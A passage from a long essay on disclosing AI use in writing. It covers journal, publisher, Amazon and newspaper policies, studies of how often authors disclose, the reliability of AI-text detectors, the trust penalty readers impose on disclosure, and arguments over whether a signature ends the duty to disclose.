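The ban on opinion pieces needs a different explanation. Readers of a clinical trial mostly want to know what happened to the patients, which a chatbot's prose doesn't change, but readers of an opinion piece want the judgment of the person who signed it. If that judgment came from somewhere else, they have no data to fall back on. *AI, libraries, and literacy*, by the editors of the *Journal of the Medical Library Association*, similarly calls writing "a unique and valuable form of thinking" through which researchers decide what to tell readers, but it asks for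 detailed disclosure rather than a ban.

*Authorship Statement for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from a journal on university teaching, addresses the underlying worry more directly than *JAMA*'s rule does. It forbids authors to have AI generate a manuscript's substantive scholarly contribution, whatever the article type. *JAMA*'s rule is cruder but easier to apply, because an editor can tell whether a submission is a letter but not where its scholarly contribution came from.

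The ban on AI drafting will also affect some people it shouldn't. A cardiologist who has a good objection to a trial but writes poor English can't give a chatbot her notes and ask for a letter. She can probably write the letter in her own language and have AI translate it, if she discloses that. The rule makes these two cases look more different than they are, though in the translated letter she at least chose every point and its order.

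A ban is no easier to enforce than a disclosure rule, since both rely mostly on the author's word. It may even make honesty rarer, because an author who has already drafted a letter with a chatbot could previously have admitted it, and now has to withdraw the letter or lie. The ban does give *JAMA* some protection for its editors' time. Under a disclosure rule, the flood of letters could have continued with an acknowledgment at the bottom of each, and editors would still have had to read them. Many of those authors were probably unaware that anyone minded rather than dishonest, and a clear ban will stop some of them.

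*JAMA*'s editors don't let an author leave the drafting of an opinion piece to a machine, even if they supply the argument and have the standing to make it. That is stricter than Paul Gigot's position on Druckenmiller's column.

### Telling the editor and telling the reader

An author can disclose to whoever decides whether to publish a text, or to the people who read it afterwards. An editor who learns that a chatbot wrote the literature review can look up the references, ask for earlier drafts or turn the paper down, while a reader can only decide how far to trust it.

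Many journals ask authors to disclose AI use both in the manuscript and to the editors at submission. *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors* (Reiter and Berinsky 2026) requires authors at the *American Journal of Political Science* to disclose it in the manuscript's text or footnotes and again in a questionnaire at submission. John Benjamins, which publishes mainly in linguistics, suggests putting the same statement in the article and the accompanying letter, and warns that failure to disclose may be grounds for rejection. Cambridge University Press asks that AI use be "declared and described to readers".

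| Policy | Correcting grammar | Rewriting for clarity | Drafting text | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | No exemption | Disclose | Disclose | Editor and reader |
| COPE | No exemption | Disclose | Disclose | Reader |
| Springer Nature | Should be declared | Should be declared | Disclose, with human oversight | Reader |
| Elsevier | Exempt | Disclose if structure or organisation changes substantively | Disclose | Reader; editor can ask for records |
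| *Science* | Exempt | Exempt | Disclose | Editor and reader |
| *JAMA* | Exempt | Disclose | Disclose; barred in opinion pieces, letters and comments | Reader |

Editors see every disclosure before readers do, so the last column records only where the policy asks for something extra. Under Elsevier's policy, the published article carries a short declaration naming the tool, its purpose and the extent of the authors' oversight. Authors should also keep a fuller record, which may include prompts, outputs and tracked changes, and provide it if an editor asks. California's police law similarly requires a notice on the report and a first draft kept on file. Both arrangements give readers a brief notice and let someone with a reason to doubt it investigate further.

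Zhang (2026), in *Updated generative AI policies for journals*, says Elsevier wants readers, reviewers and editors to see where AI played "a meaningful role". But many readers may miss the declaration, because it usually sits at the end with the funding statement and acknowledgements, whereas the EU's code calls for the letters "AI" near the headline. A doctor who reads only the abstract and the main table won't see it. Weaver and colleagues consider putting the information in the relevant section instead, so the methods section would say, for example, that AI chose the statistical test. This suits AI used in research but leaves no obvious place to mention that AI wrote the introduction.

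They also worry about papers with no AI statement, whose authors may have used no AI, used some but thought it too minor to mention, hidden their use, or never considered the question. Readers of unlabelled newspaper articles face much the same problem. One proposed remedy is to require a statement in every paper, even if it only confirms that the authors used no AI above the threshold, as many journals already do for conflicts of interest. This wouldn't stop authors who are willing to lie, but it would prompt those who forgot, and anyone hiding their use would have to make a false statement instead of saying nothing. Critics object that the requirement singles out AI and adds another form to a long list.

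The consultation also asks whether authors should describe their checking. "The authors reviewed and edited all AI-generated content" is close to useless, because everyone will write it. In one of the drafters' fuller examples, a named author compares every cited study with the original publication. Readers could then see what the human did, which is usually more helpful than knowing that a chatbot was involved, and an editor would know whom to ask if a citation turned out to be false. The objection is that this adds paperwork, which seems fair for a paper in which AI only drafted the introduction.

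These rules are still changing. PLOS, a large open-access publisher, announced further revisions on 2 December 2026 in an editorial by Routledge (2026), *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*.

### Novels and Amazon

Since September 2023, Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, has required authors to tell Amazon when a book contains AI-generated text, images or translations. Amazon doesn't show this information to buyers on the book's sales page. Its threshold for disclosure also differs from that of most journals. Authors needn't report AI that edited or refined text they wrote themselves. But they must report text the AI produced, and here too the duty remains however heavily they revise it.

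The declaration is of some use to Amazon, which was dealing with a wave of hastily produced books and in the same month limited authors to three new titles a day. It doesn't help a parent choose between two guides to childhood vaccines.

In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched a "Human Authored" mark that writers can put on a book whose text a person wrote, with allowance for minor help such as spell-checking. Readers can see the mark themselves, and it doesn't require anyone to disclose machine-written text. Like Amazon's form, however, it relies on the author's word. If the mark became common, readers might also start to suspect books without it, including those by writers who hadn't applied.

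A dispute over a horror novel in March 2026 exposed a gap in all of these schemes. Hachette cancelled its American edition of *Shy Girl*, which the author had first self-published, after suspicions spread that AI had written parts of it. The author denied writing the book with AI and said an acquaintance she had hired to edit the self-published version had used it. If so, she was in the same position as Peter LoDuca, who signed a court filing without knowing where its cases came from. Authors can't disclose AI use they don't know about, whether on a publisher's questionnaire or for a certificate. And if someone had declared the earlier edition's AI text to Amazon, Hachette couldn't have looked it up.

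### Newspapers

Newsrooms write their own codes, which tend to require an editor's review before AI-generated material reaches readers. Under *The Guardian*'s 2023 principles, journalists could include significant AI-generated elements only for a specific benefit, with human oversight and a senior editor's explicit permission. The newspaper also promised to be open with readers when it did this. The *Financial Times* has a stricter policy that bans AI writing, but it still published Hausmann's column.

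Such codes work on text that passes through the newsroom. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer supplement that recommended 15 books, 10 of which did not exist but were attributed to real authors. A freelancer had used a chatbot to prepare the list for King Features, which sells ready-made material to newspapers, and admitted that he hadn't checked it. The paper's own journalists hadn't reviewed the supplement either. Everyone in the chain could assume that somebody earlier had checked it. An editor could have caught the error with a ten-minute online search, and would have had a reason to look if the freelancer had told anyone about the chatbot.

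Disclosure rules are also weak for guest columns, because the writers aren't staff and may never have seen the code. Asking about AI use on the submission form would at least inform the editor, who could then decide whether readers needed a note. But an editor who knows won't necessarily tell readers, as the *Wall Street Journal* showed when it left Druckenmiller's column without a note.

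## Do writers disclose, and what happens when they do?

Scientific journals are the best place to see whether disclosure rules work, because thousands of them have had such rules for several years and anyone can search the published papers for the required statements.

### How many authors disclose

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, studied 5,114 journals from the most-cited quarter of their fields and 5.2 million papers published in them between January 2021 and June 2025. About 70% of the journals had a policy on authors' use of AI. Nearly all of these policies (3,556) required disclosure, while 27 banned AI and two allowed it without disclosure. He and Bu also searched the methods and acknowledgements of 75,172 full-text papers published since the start of 2023, and found statements that AI had helped with the writing in 76 of them (about 0.1%).

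The share of papers disclosing AI use grew from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later, but AI use grew too. He and Bu estimated how much AI text the papers contained by treating their vocabulary as a mixture of typical human and typical AI word choices. By that estimate, there were about 40 AI-assisted papers for each one that disclosed AI use by early 2025.

AI use grew as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one. That is a slightly unfair test, since only 27 of the policies tried to stop it. It is more worrying that two thirds of the 76 disclosures appeared in journals with a policy. About 70% of all the journals had one, so this is roughly what would have happened if the policies had no effect on disclosure either. (He and Bu didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some papers may be older than the rule they seem to break.)

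Medical journals that ask authors directly get more disclosures. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), a reposted medical news article, reports that authors declared AI use in 3.3% of the more than 105,000 manuscripts submitted to the 13 JAMA Network journals from August 2023, when the journals began requiring disclosure, through October 2025. The rate rose from 1.71% to 5.97% over that period.

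The BMJ Group made its question about AI use compulsory in April 2024. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues report in *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* that over the next seven months, authors disclosed AI use in 5.7% of 25,114 submissions to 49 journals.

Two studies of published articles found similar rates of disclosure. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found statements in 51 of 2,046 articles, and *Lexical Diffusion* found them in 28 of 633 articles in one ophthalmology journal. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a much lower rate in *JAMA Network Open*. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* reports that 15 of 7,251 articles published there between January 2022 and March 2025 acknowledged a chatbot's help with the writing.

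Computer scientists disclose much more often. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, used a language model to search papers for two conferences for disclosure statements, after checking its accuracy against human readers. They found statements in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and in 40% of the 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology.

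| Papers | Where the disclosure would appear | Share with a disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Leading journals in all fields, since 2023 | Methods or acknowledgements | 0.1% |
| *JAMA Network Open*, published articles | Acknowledgements | 0.2% |
| Medical education journals, published articles | The article | 2.5% |
| JAMA Network, submissions | Declaration at submission | 3.3% |
| *Ophthalmology Science*, published articles | The article | 4.4% |
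| BMJ Group, submissions | Compulsory question at submission | 5.7% |
| EMNLP 2025, accepted papers | The paper or a checklist | 40% |
| ICLR 2026, submissions | A separate section of the paper | 64% |

### Why the rates differ

Part of the spread comes from where researchers looked. He and Bu searched only the methods and acknowledgements, although they note that many journals ask for the disclosure statement just before the references. Their 0.1% is therefore probably too low. It also covers papers from early 2023, most of which their authors must have written before hearing of ChatGPT.

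Readers also seem to see only a fraction of the disclosures that editors receive. An interim count by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, found that authors declared AI use in 4.1% of submissions to *JAMA Network Open*. Wolfrath and colleagues found an acknowledgement in 0.2% of the journal's published articles. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Wolfrath's articles go back to 2022 and the search covered only acknowledgements of writing help that named a chatbot. But even if all 15 acknowledgements came from the half of the period after the disclosure rule began, the rate for that half would be only about 0.4%.

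Some disclosures are missing from the published record because the journals never published the papers. Across the JAMA Network, authors declared AI use more often in manuscripts that were rejected or withdrawn before review. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, found a similar pattern when they ran a detector over manuscripts submitted to American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) journals. Editors had rejected the flagged manuscripts far more often before review. Most of their authors had disclosed nothing, so prejudice against disclosure is unlikely to explain the difference. The papers may have been weaker, or the editors may have recognised the prose.

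The gap between medicine and computer science is harder to explain. ICLR encouraged authors to write a separate section about AI, so a missing one is easy to notice, while EMNLP let them use a checklist. These formats might explain some of the difference between the two conferences, although the EMNLP figure covers only accepted papers. They can't explain the BMJ Group's 5.7%, because its authors had to answer a question about AI and nearly all reported not using it. Computer scientists build these tools and probably expect their colleagues to use them, so they risk less by admitting it.

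Surveys make the gap between AI use and disclosure look larger than it is. AlFayyad and colleagues compare their 5.7% disclosure rate with surveys in which 28% to 76% of researchers had used AI. But such surveys count a researcher who once asked a chatbot for an idea as a user, even if that researcher wrote the next five papers without AI.

### How reliable are estimates of hidden use?

Low disclosure rates matter only if many authors use AI, which researchers mostly estimate with detectors. Wolfrath and colleagues ran their 7,251 articles through Originality.AI, a commercial detector, which flagged 195 as probably containing more than 10% AI text. Only six of those (3.1%) included a disclosure.

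Some of the 195 are surely mistakes. In the months before chatbots became popular, the detector flagged between 0% and 2.2% of articles. If it wrongly flagged 1% throughout, about 73 of the 195 would be false alarms, which would cut the number of apparent rule-breakers by more than a third. False alarms matter less towards the end of the period. In March 2025 the detector flagged 11.3% of articles, and even a 2.2% error rate would explain only about a fifth of those.

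The detector also misses some chatbot use. It flagged only six of the 15 articles whose authors admitted using a chatbot. In the other nine, the authors may have used one too lightly to reach the 10% threshold, but the detector still can't give a reliable count of undisclosed use.

The cancer journals provide firmer evidence. Evanko and Di Natale used Pangram, the detector the Maryland researchers used on newspapers. They first ran it on 18,467 abstracts submitted before ChatGPT existed, and it wrongly flagged 40, or 0.22%. In 2024 it flagged 2,749 of 11,959 abstracts, or 23%. At the earlier error rate, only about 26 of those would be false alarms. Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, quotes a *Nature* report that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use, although the publisher required it.

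So detector error can't explain the gap at the AACR, though the 2022 error rate may be a little out of date, since people who read a lot of chatbot prose may start to write like it. It is less clear whether all the flagged authors had something to declare. Pangram couldn't separate abstracts that a chatbot wrote from those it translated or edited, and He and Bu's method has the same weakness. Many journals don't require authors to disclose help with grammar. An author who asked a chatbot only for that could still have an abstract flagged, and might honestly believe that no disclosure was due.

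Much of the gap could remain even under generous assumptions. He and Bu's ratio is 40 AI-assisted papers per disclosure. If half of those papers used only exempt help, 20 needed a disclosure. If the search also found only one in five of the disclosures that authors made, there would be five disclosures for those 20 papers, or one for every four, which is close to the ratio at the cancer journals. Both assumptions are guesses, but non-disclosure would have to be much rarer than either study suggests for the rules to look successful.

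### What authors disclose

Readers may learn little from a disclosure statement. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions, and shared authors didn't explain the repetition. In it, the submitters reported using a language model to polish the prose, denied that it had shaped the research and took full responsibility for the text. Pangram classified the statement itself as AI-generated.

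The 95 statements with this ready-made wording are fewer than 1% of the ICLR statements, and the wording may be accurate for every paper that uses it, because polishing is the most common use of AI. But an author who pastes in a ready-made disclosure has probably not thought very hard about what there was to disclose.

Authors tend to disclose the uses of AI that their colleagues see least need to disclose. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists how necessary disclosure was for 21 research tasks. The researchers rated it most necessary for generating artificial data sets and much less necessary for improving a paper's readability. Yet 96.5% of the ICLR statements mentioned editing, and about 2% mentioned artificial data. While 71% of the researchers expected authors to accept responsibility for the work in their statements, only 23% of the ICLR statements and 2% of the EMNLP ones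 included this. Almost half of the ICLR statements listed tasks that the authors had *not* given to AI, the detail that the researchers cared about least.

Editing is probably far more common than generating data, so its prominence in disclosures isn't suspicious in itself. But authors who disclose have a reason to choose the mildest accurate description, and perhaps to understate their use slightly. In the JAMA Network's figures, 67.7% of disclosed uses concerned language and only 5.5% concerned drafting, but outsiders can't tell how many of the uses reported as language were actually drafting.

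### Why writers keep quiet

People often leave AI off the byline even when little is at stake. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) had 30 people produce four postcards each. Participants wrote one card themselves. For the others, they edited text from GPT-3, a language model older than ChatGPT, chose among several of its versions, or accepted a single text as generated. They published the cards on a website with a space for the author's name.

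In a study by Draxler and colleagues, participants mostly felt that AI-written cards belonged to the AI rather than to them. Yet for each of the three AI methods, only six or seven of the 30 participants mentioned AI as an author, and most of the others signed with their own names. Training the model on a participant's own writing made no clear difference. The researchers call this gap between felt ownership and declared authorship the AI ghostwriter effect. No employer or journal was watching, so fear of punishment can't fully explain it.

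Seventeen of the 30 thought that labels on AI-assisted text should not be mandatory. One thought it was fine to leave them off "as long as the person using the AI reviews the text", which is almost the same as the EU's exception for public-interest text. Another expected recipients to be offended that someone couldn't be bothered to write. Among the 13 who wanted mandatory labels, one said that leaving them off felt like cheating.

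Fang and colleagues cite the study for the claim that people credit an AI less readily than a human helper. In its second experiment, with 96 people, however, participants thought the text belonged more to the ghostwriter when they believed the ghostwriter was human, but the mismatch between whose text they felt it was and whose name appeared on it was also larger. People seem quite willing to put their own names on the work of human ghostwriters too, which fits the history of speechwriting better than the idea that AI is uniquely easy to leave uncredited.

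Scientists risk more by disclosing than postcard writers do. He and Bu suggest that authors fear stricter scrutiny, biased reviewers and damage to their reputations. Evanko and Di Natale found that authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to use AI, so a reviewer may infer from a note about language help that the author isn't a native speaker. Mohapatra and Pruthi propose hiding such notes from reviewers until they have finished their reviews.

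Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, told Bradford in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* that he would call non-disclosure a lie, and compared it to hiding a conflict of interest. But he also blamed publishers for exempting "light editing" without saying where it ends.

That vagueness gives authors an innocent reason not to disclose. Matsubara found that a chatbot gave nearly identical outputs when asked to check grammar and when asked to edit the manuscript, although *JAMA* requires disclosure only for the second. *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions* attributes the low rates partly to differing views about what needs disclosing. Commenting on Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026), a reader who had used speech-recognition software for years because of a disability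 complained that it, too, is a form of AI.

Clearer rules would help authors who are confused about disclosure but not those who are afraid of it, and we can't tell from these studies how many authors are in each group. The distinction matters less than it might, because authors who fear the consequences of disclosing have good reason to take advantage of unclear rules by reading "light editing" broadly.

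### What readers do with a disclosure

Fang and colleagues cite a survey of over 6,000 people by Trusting News, an organisation that advises newsrooms, in which 93.8% wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI. Saying yes to such a question takes no effort, so the figure is better evidence of how many people object to disclosure than of how many would read it.

In all 13 experiments run by Schilke and Reimann (2025), people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI, who ranged from professors to investment funds. AZ Big Media reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that AI had helped with grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less. Neither softer wording nor mandatory disclosure removed the loss of trust. The loss was smaller, but still present, among people who like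 technology and think AI is accurate.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust after disclosure to people regarding AI use as a departure from how the work ought to be done. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* develops this explanation with another experiment and a replication, in which disclosure made the AI user seem less typical, committed and authentic, and therefore less trustworthy.

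*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants, in which people rated creative writing lower when they believed that an AI had written it or helped to write it.

Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, showed 261 people in Japan several kinds of short text, such as a campaign speech, an encyclopedia entry and a letter to a friend in hospital. Participants rated the author, were told that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text, and rated the author again. AI had in fact written all of the texts, so the second rating could change only because of what participants now believed. Ratings of trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability generally fell, most of all for social and personal writing. People who knew more about AI were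 more forgiving.

On that evidence, the health director would lose a good deal by disclosing AI help with a condolence letter, rather less with the weekly case bulletin, and probably something in between with the measles column.

People can consistently demand disclosure and then penalize it, just as a buyer asks whether a used car has been in a crash in order to pay less if it has. Whether the penalty is justified depends on the text. A reader who thinks less of a machine-written condolence letter has learned something relevant. But a parent who trusts the measles column less may be making a mistake if the director checked every figure and the note mentioned only the chatbot.

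Disclosure can also raise trust, as it did in a 2026 experiment by Akpinar and colleagues that Mohapatra and Pruthi summarise. Participants judged summaries of research. Without a disclosure, they speculated about whether a machine had written the text instead of judging its quality, and a disclosure ended that speculation. They found human text edited by AI the clearest. Text wholly written by AI still came last for trust and quality.

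The difference probably depends on what readers assume when they see no disclosure. Disclosure counts against the writer when readers had assumed a human wrote the text, but it can reassure readers who already suspected a chatbot to learn that AI only edited it. As suspicion spreads, the penalty could shrink for writers who use AI lightly and stay about the same for those who use it heavily. The University of Arizona, where Schilke and Reimann work, treats it as an open question whether the penalty will fade.

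Readers can lose trust in a writer and still accept the argument. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* reports on two 2022 experiments in which people believed AI-written news less when they knew its origin. But when Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages on public policy in 2025, the messages shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. A label naming AI as the author made no significant difference, although nearly all the participants believed it. The health director may therefore lose some personal standing by labeling a message, while parents remain just as persuaded to book a second dose. A label would do equally little to weaken a chatbot's case against the vaccine.

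### Does it cost more to be found out?

Schilke and Reimann found that admitting AI use reduced trust, but having someone else expose it reduced trust more.

Nakano and colleagues' results may also partly reflect exposure rather than disclosure. Their participants learned about the AI from the researchers, after forming an impression of the author. That is closer to what happened to Rob Ashton's Reddit audience than to reading a note above a column before starting it. A writer who discloses at the outset might see a smaller drop than the study found.

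The consequences of exposure vary in real cases. Ashton apologised, and Hachette cancelled a novel, but Stanley Druckenmiller admitted using AI only after readers had noticed and seems to have suffered little for it. He had money, a reputation and a newspaper willing to defend him. A junior researcher or a first-time candidate has less protection, so the experiments, which mostly ask people to judge strangers, may better reflect what would happen to them than what happened to him.

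Whether disclosing preserves more trust than staying silent also depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a writer loses 10 units of trust by disclosing and 20 by being exposed. Staying silent then loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. If the chance is one in 50, the loss from exposure would have to be 500 units, 50 times the loss from disclosing, for the two choices to be equal. None of the experiments suggests a difference near that size.

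### What the rules reward

A journal can change this calculation by adding a punishment, such as retraction, or by catching more people. Punishment does little if exposure is rare. Catching more people means using detectors, and a journal that acted on them would accuse some authors wrongly and others over help that its rules exempt from disclosure. The AACR's experience with peer reviewers suggests that a ban without much enforcement works only briefly. After it banned them from using generative AI in late 2023, flagged reviews fell from 46 to 34 in a quarter, then began rising again.

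Making it easier for authors to disclose looks more promising. A disclosure statement is unlikely to attract attention at ICLR, where most papers carry one, but it still makes a paper stand out at a medical journal where about one author in 20 discloses. That may help keep disclosure rare, since each author who doesn't disclose makes it slightly more awkward for the next one to do so. But nobody has tested this by giving a disclosure rule or form to some authors and not others, and the conferences and journals differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to settle the question.

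The trust penalty also suggests how strongly the EU's exception might encourage publishers to check machine-written text. If a label lowers trust in a publisher by anything like the 16% to 20% that Schilke and Reimann measured, it is worth paying for a proper check to avoid the label. California's notice on police reports gives no such incentive.

Careful writers have the least to gain from disclosing. Exposure often starts with a mistake, like the invented cases in *Mata*, the false references in Deloitte's report or the imaginary books in the *Chicago Sun-Times*. A director who verifies every sentence of the measles column removes most of the clues that would show a chatbot was used. If that director discloses anyway, parents may trust the column less than one by a colleague who used the same chatbot, checked nothing, happened to get the facts right and didn't disclose.

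## Should the duty to disclose end when a person adopts the text?

If a careful writer has no duty to mention the chatbot, the trust that disclosure costs is lost for nothing.

Laws and journal policies can require disclosure whatever the moral answer, but people still have to decide what they owe each other where no rule applies. Some think it is enough for a person to sign the text, while others think readers are entitled to know about the AI no matter who signs. Some take a middle position, that it depends on what the reader relies on. Others think nobody should use a machine to write certain texts, even if they disclose it.

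### A signature is enough

On this view, the person who signs a text vouches for it, and how they drafted it is their own business. Readers need somebody to answer for the claims, and the signer does that equally well whether they used a dictionary, a secretary or a chatbot. Axios reported that Druckenmiller told NOTUS he writes with AI for the same reason he uses a calculator for maths problems. The podcast host Joe Weisenthal, whom Nover quotes, pointed out that underlings had long written op-eds for prominent people without much controversy. He thinks the only lasting question will be whether the writing is good.

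The calculator comparison suits Druckenmiller, who knew what he wanted to argue, better than it suits the director, who started with only a topic.

The most careful argument for leaving the choice to the writer is narrower. In *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues (2025) discuss only researchers who use AI to revise their own text for grammar, style and readability. Three of the four had joined other journal editors in 2023 in calling for full disclosure, so the paper partly explains why they changed their minds. It answers the usual reasons for disclosure one at a time.

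One reason for requiring disclosure is that researchers shouldn't take credit for a machine's work. Hosseini and colleagues reply that researchers don't thank the post office that carried their samples or the word processor, though few could submit a paper without one. They expect AI help with prose to stop needing acknowledgment too, as companies build it into ordinary writing software. Authors also couldn't keep track of which tool changed which sentence, and nobody expects them to track their use of a thesaurus.

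Another reason for requiring disclosure is that it helps readers judge a paper's claims. Critics agree that it would if authors named the tool, the prompt and the sentences affected, but hardly anyone will do that. Readers will instead get a line saying that ChatGPT improved the readability, which doesn't help them judge the claims.

Disclosure could also help editors enforce their policies, but Hosseini and colleagues knew of no journal that banned this kind of help. They worry that notes about language help would bias editors and reviewers against authors who aren't native English speakers. They instead propose optional checkboxes on the submission form for uses such as grammar checks or summarising. The answers would become visible only after the journal publishes the article.

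Their argument that a mandate is superfluous if nobody can police it is weaker. Journals can't reliably detect undisclosed payments from drug companies either, but few people think they should stop asking about them. A rule that depends on the author's word still gives honest authors an instruction and leaves liars worse off when the truth comes out.

The paper also doesn't cover the measles column. Hosseini and colleagues exclude text that AI writes from scratch, because it draws on published work without showing whose ideas it uses. They think this line is easy to draw because the software does what the user asks. But Matsubara's chatbot gave nearly the same output whether he asked it to check grammar or to edit, which suggests otherwise. Ren LaForme of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, raised the same difficulty over Hausmann's shortened column, asking, "When does an editing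 tool become a writing tool?" (quoted in Drezner, 2026, *The Professor and the Plutocrat and AI*).

The more serious problem for this view is that readers often want something from a text that the signer can't supply by vouching for it. In *There should have been an op-ed here but you filed AI slop*, Moloney describes a lawyer who promised the London newspaper *City AM* a piece on inheritance tax and sent 600 words that Moloney judged to be AI-generated. The lawyer may have been ready to defend every sentence, but Moloney had wanted an article that drew on the lawyer's years of experience, and being willing to answer for the text didn't make it one.

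Paul Gigot defended Druckenmiller's column by arguing that the *Journal* had dealt with Druckenmiller for many years, so "nobody can doubt that his op-ed is his genuine opinion". Readers who already know what a writer thinks lose little if a machine phrases it. That argument works for a famous investor, but not for a student or a lawyer pitching to a newspaper for the first time, whose text may be all the reader has to go on.

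Public reactions don't follow this logic closely. Drezner, an academic dean, contrasts the scorn Hausmann received with the mild reaction to Druckenmiller two weeks later. Hausmann had worked on his column's central idea for more than 20 years and used AI only to shorten a draft, so he had the stronger case if a signature is enough. His breach of the *Financial Times*'s rules explains part of the difference. The rest may be because people expect professors to write their own sentences but assume that billionaires use ghostwriters.

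### Readers are entitled to know

*Editors' statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies* (Kaebnick, Magnus and colleagues, 2023), which Hosseini, Gordijn and Kaebnick signed, is still a good summary of the opposite view. The editors told authors to disclose AI use to editors, reviewers and readers, and added, "when in doubt, disclose". They wanted readers to watch for factual errors and to understand where a bias in the ideas might have come from. They also worried about authors who train a model to imitate a living scholar, and they thought the public couldn't debate AI sensibly without knowing who was using it. They compared disclosing AI use to survey researchers naming the software they used to collect and analyse their data.

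These reasons apply no matter who signs the text. A slant in the model's choice of examples can remain after a careful author reviews the text, because the author may share the slant or not notice it.

Errors are a weaker reason for disclosure than they used to be, though. In 2023, chatbots routinely invented references, but Xexéo wrote in 2026 that almost all the references ChatGPT 5.4 produced were correct. As drafts improve, warning readers to expect mistakes becomes less useful, and the warning never much helped a parent who couldn't tell which sentence to doubt.

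Being able to trace errors is useful even if they are rare. Suppose someone discovers next year that one version of a chatbot confused the schedules of two vaccines. A health department that recorded which columns came from that version could correct them in an afternoon. Without a record, it would have to reread every column. But a file in the department's office would work as well as a label in the newspaper, so traceability is a stronger reason to tell an editor or keep a log than to tell the parent.

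Some people think readers should be told that AI wrote a text, whatever the text is for. According to Nover, the investor Jason Calacanis called it "unforgivable" for a public figure to publish an AI-written piece without saying so in the first sentence. *Why you should almost never use AI to write anything*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls unlabelled AI prose "rude and misleading". It's certainly misleading when readers have good reason to assume a person wrote it, but it's more doubtful that an unlabelled parking notice misleads anyone.

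The most familiar complaint about universal disclosure is that people will paste in a standard sentence, as the submitters of 95 ICLR papers did. Xexéo blames the wording of the requirement rather than the people. His scales for what AI did to the wording, how it produced the text and who checked it can describe a whole document or a single paragraph. Using them, the director's note might read: "A chatbot drafted this from a one-line prompt. I changed two sentences and checked the vaccination figures." A parent could use that information, but disclosing it is rather embarrassing, which may be why so few writers volunteer anything like it. A determined writer could also paste in a flattering version.

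Readers also penalize people who admit to using AI. If dishonest writers avoid this penalty by not disclosing, a duty to disclose puts honest writers at a disadvantage. Defenders of the duty can reply that the penalty would shrink if everybody disclosed, but getting everybody to disclose would mean relying on detectors, which lead to false accusations.

The burden also falls unevenly. A researcher who works in English as a second language might need a note on every paper, while a native speaker with the same ideas never does. Detectors make this worse. Mirończuk cites Hu's (2026) warning of a "style tax", meaning that researchers may simplify their grammar and flatten their prose for fear of looking like a machine. Hiding the note until editors and reviewers have made their decisions, as Hosseini and colleagues suggest, would protect authors from biased reviewers but not from biased readers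 afterwards. Exempting help with language would protect them from both. Many journals already do this for grammar, but anyone who accepts the exemption can no longer claim that readers are entitled to know about every use.

### It depends on what readers rely on

A more selective rule would require the director to mention the chatbot only if the parent reasonably relies on a person having written the column. Attitudes to ghostwriting suggest such a rule. Hidden ghostwriting is acceptable in a minister's speech but scandalous in a medical review, mostly because readers expect different things from the two texts and take them to prove different things.

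*A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, argues that readers have a reason to rely on human authorship, even though an argument is equally good whoever wrote it. Readers have limited time, and outside their own specialism they miss subtle mistakes. They have to choose what to read, how far to trust the details, and how freely to let a writer's phrasing and assumptions shape their own. Knowing that a human philosopher wrote a paper is evidence that helps them make these choices.

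The post argues for rejecting AI-written philosophy, not just labeling it, partly on the premise that human experts are better thinkers than language models. That premise becomes less secure as models improve. If it stopped being true, readers might trust a paper more on learning that a machine had written it. They would still have a reason to want the information, but learning that a human had written the paper would no longer reassure them.

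Readers of many other texts have no such reason. According to an article from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre at DePauw University, people mostly care how something is made because it affects what they get. Few patients would choose hand-mixed medicine for its charm if a machine could mix it more exactly. Likewise, parents want the instructions for assembling a cot to be right.

However, readers say they want disclosure for nearly everything. Nearly all the news readers in the Trusting News survey wanted it, and Fang and colleagues cite another survey in which 60% of respondents thought it necessary even for product descriptions and taglines. Their own experiment compared texts meant for judging the writer, such as job applicants' cover letters, with texts meant to teach or entertain. The purpose had no overall effect on how necessary people thought disclosure was. If readers rely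 on human authorship as much in a casual blog post as in a cover letter, this rule amounts to universal disclosure.

One answer is that people can want to know something without relying on it. A parent who would be curious to learn about the chatbot, but would make the same decision about the second dose, hasn't been misled.

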